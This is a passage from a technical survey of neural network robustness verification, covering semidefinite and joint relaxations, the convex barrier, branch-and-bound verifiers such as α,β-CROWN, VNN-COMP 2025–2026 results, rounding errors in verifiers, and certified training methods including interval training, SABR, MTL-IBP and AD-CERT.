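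To reduce the computation, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, write the n × n matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This leaves 2n unknowns instead of about n²/2. The new problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one, and that value would not be a sound lower bound. After solving, the method therefore tries to prove that the solution is globally optimal for the relaxation.

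The tests used small random networks with two inputs. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The ordinary semidefinite bound grew looser as the networks became wider or deeper. In a separate timing test, solving the relaxation directly ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The two-column method scaled much better, but proving optimality still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the method cannot yet produce certificates for large networks. Nobody yet knows whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on large trained networks.

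### Keeping the shape of a Euclidean ball

Bound propagation works better in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm because pre-activation bounds describe a box, which fits loosely around a round ℓ2 ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times for a digit image with 784 pixels.

SDP-CROWN (2025) reduced this loss by deriving its linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation over the box and an ellipsoid together, but the ellipsoid's axes had to line up with the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually rotates and squeezes the ball, so an aligned ellipsoid around the result can be much too large in the directions where the true set is thin. Chiu and colleagues keep the true shape by describing the pre-activations as all values Wx + b with x in the previous ellipsoid, which is exact for the first layer.

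Bounds over this set require a large matrix to be positive semidefinite. The method replaces that with a stronger but simpler test, which compares each diagonal entry with the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The test is sound because any matrix that passes it is positive semidefinite, and it needs only sums and comparisons that run well on a graphics processor. These are the certified accuracies for ℓ2 perturbations, on networks whose training did not restrain how fast their outputs can change:

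| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN, with splitting | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image, with splitting | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training, 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

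Without splitting, the affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks. For the adversarially trained digit network, the gap between certified and attack-tested accuracy is now 2 percentage points, so the earlier failures to certify that network were due almost entirely to the verifiers' limitations. The comparison omits GCP-CROWN because its solver cannot generate proper cuts for ℓ2 perturbations.

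### The universal convex barrier

Adding enough joint constraints makes the bounds exact for a network with one hidden layer, as the small network illustrates, but not always for deeper networks. Mao and colleagues give an example where any relaxation that treats one layer at a time gives inexact bounds, even if it uses the joint hull of every neuron in the layer.

The example takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

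u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5),

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5),

f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

The second hidden layer computes each absolute value with two ReLUs. The two pre-activations in the first layer add up to −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is therefore at most 1, and

f = 2 − (u1 + u2) ≥ 1.

If one of them is zero, its absolute value contributes 1 and the other cannot be negative, so f is again at least 1. The true minimum is 1.

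The input (−1, −1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). A sound convex relaxation of the first layer must contain both points, so it also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The second layer's constraints link u1 and u2 only to that layer's own values, so to be sound they must allow every point that the first layer's constraints allow, including (1, 1). At that point all four ReLUs output 0 and f = 0, so the lower bound on f is at most 0. If the margin were f − 0.5, the input would be robust with a margin of 0.5, but no relaxation of this kind could certify it.

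Multiplying the output weights by a constant T increases the error from 1 to T, so the bound can be arbitrarily loose. Mao and colleagues prove that such a network exists for every error size and every input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem, since even a method that takes the exact convex hull of any 99% of consecutive layers fails on some networks. The proof inserts layers that pass their inputs through unchanged between the two halves of the example, until no block of layers contains enough of both halves to connect them. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks, so Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. Only the hull of all the layers at once avoids it. GCP-CROWN's cuts can involve every layer, so the theorem does not limit them directly, and the difficulty is finding enough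 of them.

### Two ways to restore exactness

One way is to change the network without changing the function it computes. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction adds a polynomial number of neurons that copy the input forward, so the last layer keeps information the relaxation would otherwise lose. Joint relaxations differ here from the triangle relaxation, which is not exact on any network that computes the maximum of two numbers. The method is not yet practical, because computing the joint hulls of the widened layers may be intractable.

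The other way is to divide the input region into convex pieces. The relaxation is exact on a piece if the piece's image after every layer is still a convex polytope. In the example, three pieces are enough:

| Piece | Image in (u1, u2) | f on the piece | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-activation at least 1 | Segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0) | u1 | 1 |
| Second pre-activation at least 1 | Segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2) | u2 | 1 |
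| Both at most 1 | Triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 − u1 − u2 | 1 |

The smallest of the three minima is 1, the exact answer. Splitting until every ReLU stays on or stays off within each piece would take six pieces, because each of the four neurons in the second layer changes state somewhere and the first layer adds more boundaries. Mao and colleagues prove that a joint relaxation never needs more pieces than there are on-off patterns, while relaxing neurons separately needs at least that many in the worst case.

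Fewer pieces do not guarantee a shorter running time, because each joint relaxation takes longer to compute. Claudio Ferrari and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2022 and, according to Mao and colleagues, got the best overall results by applying joint constraints before splitting.

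## Splitting into cases to reach a definite answer

A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, over a whole set of inputs is linear there and needs no relaxation. A verifier can therefore eliminate an unstable neuron by splitting the perturbation ball into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off, and bounding each separately. Branch and bound repeats this until it has proved every part robust or found a counterexample. It is complete, unlike the fast relaxations it builds on, and the best-performing verifiers now use it.

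### Bound, test, split

```
open = [the whole ball, with no splits]
while open is not empty:
    take a case from open
    compute a linear lower bound on the margin in this case
    if its minimum is positive: continue        # proved
    x = the input that minimises the bound
    if margin(x) ≤ 0: return "counterexample found"
    choose an unstable neuron with pre-activation z
    add the cases "z ≤ 0" and "z ≥ 0" to open
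return "certified"
```

The loop must end, because n unstable neurons allow at most 2ⁿ combinations of splits. Once a case has no unstable neurons, the network is linear on it, and a verifier can compute the true minimum of the margin there. If the minimum is positive, the case is proved robust; otherwise, the input that attains it is a real counterexample. The search usually stops long before every unstable neuron has been split, since a positive bound on a case also covers every smaller case inside it. Most tools also run an attack such as PGD, because a single counterexample ends the search.

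On the small network at ε = 1, the backward pass from earlier sections gives these bounds:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | Proved |

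Three cases are enough to prove that the input is robust. The exact solution needed four, but when z1 ≤ 0 the bound already proves robustness without a split on z2. For a general ε, the minimum in each of the three cases is 2.5 − 2ε, so the certified radius is now 1.25, the same as the critical radius. At ε = 1.3, the verifier finds a counterexample before it splits anything, because the first bound is lowest at x1 = 1.3, where the real margin is −0.1.

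### Enforcing the splits

The backward pass minimizes its linear bound over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case. This does not affect the bounds in the table, because each minimum is attained at an input inside its own case. In general, though, ignoring the split constraints can make the bound much too low.

Suppose that a network also subtracts x2 through a skip connection, and that the verifier has to bound 1.5 − h1 − h2 − x2 in the case z1 ≤ 0. Then h1 = 0, and the upper line for the second neuron is h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, so the bound is

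0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 = 0.5 − z1/2.

Its minimum over the ball is −0.5, at the input (1, 1). But z1 = 2 there, so this input lies outside the case.

β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In a case with z ≤ 0, the product βz is never positive, so adding it to a lower bound gives another valid lower bound. In a case with z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz instead. The example becomes

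0.5 + (β − 1/2)z1,

whose minimum over the ball is 0.5 − 2|β − 1/2|. At β = 0 this is the old bound of −0.5. At β = 1/2 it is 0.5, which is the true minimum in this case.

In the backward pass, each split adds one number to one coefficient, so enforcing it takes almost no extra computation. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of α-CROWN. Once every unstable neuron is split, the remaining problem is a linear program, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum. If no input satisfies all the splits of a case, the bound can grow without limit, so the verifier discards the case. Without multipliers, the verifier could be left with cases it can neither prove nor split further.

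α,β-CROWN is the verifier built around this method. Its developers describe it in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It also uses cutting planes, as in GCP-CROWN, and for smaller networks it can hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with the pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN as a starting point.

### Choosing the neuron

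Splitting on a neuron that barely affects the margin can double the work and achieve little or nothing, because both halves have almost the same bound as before and the verifier has to prove each of them. Even with useful splits, the number of cases grows quickly. If every split raises the bound by 0.1 in both halves, a case whose bound starts at −1 must be split into about 1,000 cases, and one whose bound starts at −2 into about a million.

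A simple rule is to split the neuron with the widest pre-activation interval. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes a verifier by Rudy Bunel and colleagues that instead computes quick bounds for the halves each candidate split would produce, then picks the split with the tightest bounds. This takes more time per split but can avoid many later splits.

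Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that such rules ignore where the proof failed. In their example, two neurons have equal weight in the output. The first has pre-activation bounds of −2 and 18, and the second has bounds of −4 and 4, so a rule based on width would split the first. But suppose the bound is lowest at an input where the first pre-activation is 8 and the second is 0. There the upper line of the first neuron is only 1 above the true output, while that of the second is 2 above it. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes twice as much error at the input where the proof failed.

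This point requires no search, because the backward pass already gives the input that minimises its linear bound. On the small network, the first bound is 0.5 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1. The bound does not depend on x2, so the method uses the lower end of x2's range, −1. At the resulting input, (1, −1), z1 = 0 and z2 = 2. The upper line is 1 too high for z1 and exact for z2, so the rule picks z1. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the same procedure gives the input (1, 1) and picks z2.

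Li and colleagues also weight each gap by the neuron's coefficient in the relaxed network and count a gap only if it lowers the bound. They built the rule into α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Doing less work per proof

Another way to save time is to skip computing some of the bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the trees of cases that α,β-CROWN produced on five networks. Between 96.6% and 99.9% of the splits left the bound at least as high as before. The exceptions occur because the verifier chooses new slopes after each split and may choose worse ones.

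Since the bounds along a path through the tree are nearly sorted, a verifier can search for the point where they turn positive. It applies several splits at once, in larger and larger steps, until it reaches a case it can prove, then works back by bisection to the earliest one. If the first provable case is 20 splits down, checking every case on the path requires computing 21 bounds, while this search requires about 11. Each split on the path leaves another half to prove, so finding the earliest provable case reduces the remaining work. Ren and colleagues also tried predicting the position from how fast the bound rises. On 500 problems, their methods reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with two existing tools.

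Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN's developers added in 2025, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample. On the small network, the first bound rules out every input with x1 below 0.5. This is enough to certify the input without splitting, as in Ehlers' repeated linear programs. The developers report that on neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller is stable, clipping reduced the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half.

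### What verifiers could solve in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each of which at least half the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum in the regular track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. These are the scores of the leading tools, using the zero-tolerance results for 2025:

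| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the strongest tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, does the same, but its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

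One entrant, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if these fail:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
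| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Certifiably trained networks | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

The two tools found nearly the same number of counterexamples on three of the four benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN's main advantage is that it completes more proofs. The comparison overstates the effect of splitting, because α,β-CROWN also used cutting planes and ran on a graphics processor, while SuperSimple did neither. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also excluded the images that plain CROWN could prove robust.

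An overall ranking can hide the strengths of individual verifiers. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. Of the 2,500 MNIST problems for plain ReLU networks, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU-based verifiers, but only 42 were solved by all five. For the three GPU-based verifiers, the figures were 2,308 and 948. Someone checking a particular network may therefore do better with several verifiers than with the overall winner alone.

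### Limits of scale

The largest network in either competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The properties in its benchmark allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the other benchmarks has 68 million parameters, yet it belongs to a benchmark of image generators with only five inputs, on which α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances in 2026. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the input box into small pieces, which shrinks all the pre-activation intervals together.

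Splitting the input ranges does not work for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers split on neurons instead, and the difficulty then depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable and how far the first bound is below zero. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

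The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The designers choose the images at random, so part of the increase may be due to easier images.

Even networks trained to be certifiable can be slow to verify. Before the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. At ε = 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% of problems for one CIFAR-10 network and 14.3% for a wider version. Running just the wider network's timed-out problems would take more than 16 days on one machine. At ε = 8/255, 1.3% of problems timed out for both the narrower and wider versions. The competition used 60 of these problems, including 18 that had timed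 out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

Memory is a separate obstacle. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 each have about 100,000 neurons. If all the pixels can change, a full matrix of linear coefficients from one such layer back to the input has 15 billion entries and takes up 60 gigabytes, while the competition's largest graphics card had 24. A verifier can compute the matrix in pieces, but this takes longer, and every new case needs new bounds.

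Verification of transformers is much further behind. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have two or three layers, three attention heads, and only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, whereas language models in use today have billions. The designers deliberately kept these two models small and replaced the usual normalisation layers with a type that is easier to verify. The perturbation is also small, at ε = 1/255.

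Splitting helps less with transformers than with ReLU networks. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function linear on each piece, but exponentials and products of two uncertain numbers stay curved however finely the verifier splits their ranges. Each split narrows the gap between these functions and their linear bounds, but no finite number of splits removes it. α,β-CROWN can split such functions, though it may need a great many pieces.

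### Wrong verdicts

A branch-and-bound proof is valid only if its result for every case is correct. If the verifier wrongly discards one case out of 10,000, that case may contain a counterexample. Rounding errors can cause this, because the verifier stops work on a case as soon as its bound is above zero, however slightly.

The rounding attack by Jin and colleagues uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in the region around the original input to find the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attack follows this direction, recomputing it as ReLUs switch on or off, and scales the perturbation to just under the certified radius. It then samples nearby floating-point numbers and checks whether any changes the class. An ordinary attack would miss these inputs, since the perturbation may be smaller than the certified radius only in the thirteenth decimal place.

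The attack worked on linear classifiers, whose radii come from an exact formula, as well as on the digit network, whose radii came from β-CROWN. It succeeded on up to 23% of inputs for a linear digit classifier and on more than half for random linear classifiers. The success rates were lower but still above zero when Jin and colleagues required the perturbation's true size, not just its rounded size, to be within the radius.

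Subtracting a small safety margin from each radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, which depends on the number of input features and arithmetic operations and ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³ in these experiments. Some attacks still worked after the radius was reduced by 0.1. Outward rounding avoids this problem. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, protects against rounding errors when it runs on a CPU.

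In 2025, the competition's organisers also found counterexamples near the decision boundary that changed the class on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed violating the property by at most 10⁻⁶.

The tolerance mattered most for NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results conflict on at least 19. With no tolerance, the organisers counted none of NNV's verdicts as wrong, and it got the top score on that benchmark. With the tolerance, they counted 19 of its regular-track verdicts as wrong, and it fell from fifth place to sixth. For larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

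A tolerance also changes the property, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026, the organisers therefore ran each reported counterexample in a fixed software environment and required the input to lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

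Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck had none, but this is limited evidence that it is sound, because a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

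Benchmarks with known answers help to expose such errors. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. In 2025 three tools solved all 100. SobolBox, which bases its "certified" verdicts on sampled outputs, found 10 valid counterexamples and gave 33 wrong results. ACT, a 2026 entrant, also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. A value outside them reveals an error, but passing the check does not prove that the bounds are right.

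The competition's organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof could list the splits, with the slopes and multipliers used in each case. The checker could then confirm without any search that the cases (three for the small network) cover the whole ball. It would also recompute each bound, including the pre-activation bounds it depends on, with safe rounding.

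## Training networks that relaxations can certify

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that even a fast relaxation gives good bounds, whereas splitting and tighter relaxations leave the weights unchanged. It produced many of the networks with high certified accuracy in earlier sections. It usually makes a network less accurate on unperturbed inputs, and it can also make the network less robust.

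### The worst-case loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If m_i is the margin over rival class i, the cross-entropy is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)).

The loss is close to zero when every margin is large, and it keeps growing as a margin becomes more negative. Ordinary training evaluates the loss at the training inputs. Training for robustness tries to reduce the average, over the training examples, of the largest loss in each example's perturbation ball.

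Finding that largest value is as hard as verification, so training has to use an estimate. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and takes the loss at the input the attack finds, which cannot exceed the true maximum. Certified training puts a verifier's lower bounds on the margins into the formula. Lower margins mean a higher loss, so this estimate is never below the true maximum. For the small network at ε = 1, the values are:

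| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case, at (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Intervals | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Both kinds of estimate can mislead. An attack may miss adversarial examples, while training with a relaxation uses some of the network's capacity to prevent errors that could never happen.

### Training on the dual bound

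Wong and Kolter trained networks using the lower bound J from their backward pass. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins and falls when any of them rises, so replacing each margin with its lower bound J gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With the slopes fixed at u/(u − l), every step of the computation is differentiable, including the steps that produce l and u, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise this upper bound.

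| Data | ε | Clean error, normal training | Clean error, certified training | PGD error, certified training | Upper bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity sensors | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

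With normal training, the same bound certified none of the images in the three image datasets, and PGD made the networks misclassify more than 80% of them. After certified training, the MNIST network had few unstable neurons, so few needed to be relaxed.

Some runs got stuck when training started at the full ε. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter fixed every such run they saw by starting ε at 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first half of training. Computation was a larger obstacle because the method needs an extra pass for every unstable neuron. The MNIST network took five hours to train on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as normal training.

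### Training on intervals

Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds instead. They build a worst-case set of scores ẑ, in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every rival has its highest, and minimise

κ · loss(z) + (1 − κ) · loss(ẑ),

where z holds the scores at the unperturbed input. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. After a warm-up, κ falls gradually to 1/2 or 0 while ε rises to its target, which may be larger than the ε of the final test.

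The gradual increase in ε is essential because the intervals in a large untrained network can become enormous. In tests on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the accuracy of labelling every digit a 1.

On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with normal training, 3.5 seconds with interval training, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. The interval-trained networks also had better guarantees at large ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an exact solver put their robust error at no more than 8.05%, compared with 26.92% for Wong and Kolter's method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 67.96% and 79.21%. At ε = 2/255, both methods had a robust error of about 50%.

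These results were surprising because interval bounds are very loose on most networks. Training had changed these networks so that the bounds were tighter. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone certified a robust error of at most 8.21%, and the exact solver lowered this bound by only 0.16 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the solver lowered the bound by 0.48 points at ε = 8/255 and by 5.9 points at ε = 2/255.

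Interval bounds ignore cancellation between positive and negative weights, so training can lower the loss only by shrinking the weights on uncertain values or by making neurons stable. Gowal and colleagues found that the filters in the first layer became extremely sparse, and concluded that interval training strongly limits a network's capacity. In 2023, Mao, Müller and colleagues confirmed with the measurements described earlier that interval training makes the bounds nearly exact and that this tightness reduces accuracy.

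### The paradox of certified training

One would expect a tighter relaxation to be better for training, since it overestimates the loss by less. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on a separate, normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation. The certified accuracies are for convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

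| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous loss | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Low |
| CROWN with interval pre-activation bounds | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | High |
| Fast-Lin or DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | High |

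Training with intervals, the loosest relaxation, produced the best networks. This is especially puzzling in the case of hBox, which uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear relations for everything else. Its bounds are provably at least as tight as interval bounds on every network, so the weights found by interval training would score at least as well under hBox, but training with hBox did not find weights that good. The explanation must therefore lie in how gradient descent behaves on each loss.

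Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties, the first of which is continuity. CROWN's bound is discontinuous in w, for example, for the output h + 1, where h = ReLU(x + w) and x lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum of this output is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. If w is slightly negative, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 and gets a bound of 1. If w is slightly positive, it uses h ≥ x + w instead, and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. A tiny change in one weight thus lowers the bound by almost 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. hBox has similar jumps at the points where a neuron becomes stable. Interval bounds never jump, and neither do Fast-Lin's, because the slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0, and 0 as u approaches 0.

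The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose training shifts all the first-layer weights by a step δ in a fixed direction. Interval bounds are then piecewise linear in δ. In Fast-Lin and CROWN, each relaxation slope is a ratio that depends on δ, and every further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree is at most 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true function may be much simpler, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

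The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment with deliberately loosened intervals. Jovanović and colleagues widened each pre-activation interval by an amount that repeatedly fell from 2 to 0 and jumped back as the bounds changed, and they varied only how often the jumps occurred. With the fewest jumps, certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3%. With 100 times as many it was 68.0%, and with 1,000 times as many the network learned nothing. Widening every interval by a constant 2, which is looser but has no jumps, gave 73.4%. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighs the harm from a few jumps, but not from many.

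The two properties do not predict the whole ranking. CROWN with interval pre-activation bounds has both faults, yet it did better on CIFAR-10 than hBox and Fast-Lin, which each have only one. It also beat intervals on one of the two networks for Fashion-MNIST, by 41.1% to 40.4%. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but removing one fault usually made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

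The paradox does not hold in every setting. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found that tighter relaxations trained better networks for ℓ2 perturbations, and for small ℓ∞ perturbations such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They measured errors on clean and attacked images, and Wong and Kolter's method did best in these settings. The tie at 2/255 in Gowal and colleagues' results fits this pattern.

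### Mixing an attack with intervals

The certificate comes from a verifier that runs after training. Only the verifier has to be sound, so the training loss does not have to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Current methods therefore train on an estimate between the attack's loss, which is too low, and the interval loss, which is too high.

SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals over a small box instead of the whole perturbation ball. It runs an attack, places the box around the adversarial point, and shifts the box if needed to keep it inside the ball. On the small network at ε = 1, the attack finds (1, 0). A box of radius 0.1 is then centred at (0.9, 0), and both pre-activations lie between 0.7 and 1.1. The interval bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3, close to the true minimum of 0.5, whereas intervals over the whole ball gave −1.5.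 In other networks the worst input may lie outside the box, so SABR can also underestimate the loss.

MTL-IBP, from Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2024), simply takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if a parameter can move it from a lower bound on the worst-case loss to an upper bound. For some α between 0 and 1, the average equals the worst-case loss. Suppose a weak attack on the small network reaches only (0.5, 0), where the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. The interval loss is 1.70, so α = 0.18 gives the true value of 0.47. The right α varies between inputs and changes during training, so in practice developers choose a single value by trial and error.

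### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the interval loss but replaces the attack loss with a comparison to a second network, the teacher. The teacher has the same seven-layer convolutional design as the network being trained, the student. Adversarial training has already made the teacher robust to attacks, and its weights stay fixed. The loss is

(1 − α) · KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α · interval loss.

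P_t(x) is the teacher's class probabilities for the unperturbed image, and P_s(x_adv) is the student's for an image that PGD has altered to fool the student. The KL divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The student thus learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

For each class, the gradient of the first term with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Ordinary adversarial training has the same gradient, but with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. No finite scores produce those probabilities, so adversarial training keeps increasing the margins. The teacher's probabilities instead give the student finite target margins. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the target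 margin over that rival is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. Strictly speaking, the loss is not expressive, because its first term need not be a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

As in the earlier methods, ε starts at zero and rises over many passes through the data. The best α was 0.5 at the larger ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the other three settings it was 0.01 or less, which was still enough to make the student certifiable. In the results below, "attacked" accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

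| Images and ε | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified | Best earlier ReLU result, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 35.52% |
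| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.88% |

The teachers' certified accuracy is probably close to zero. Melis and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN on only ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them.

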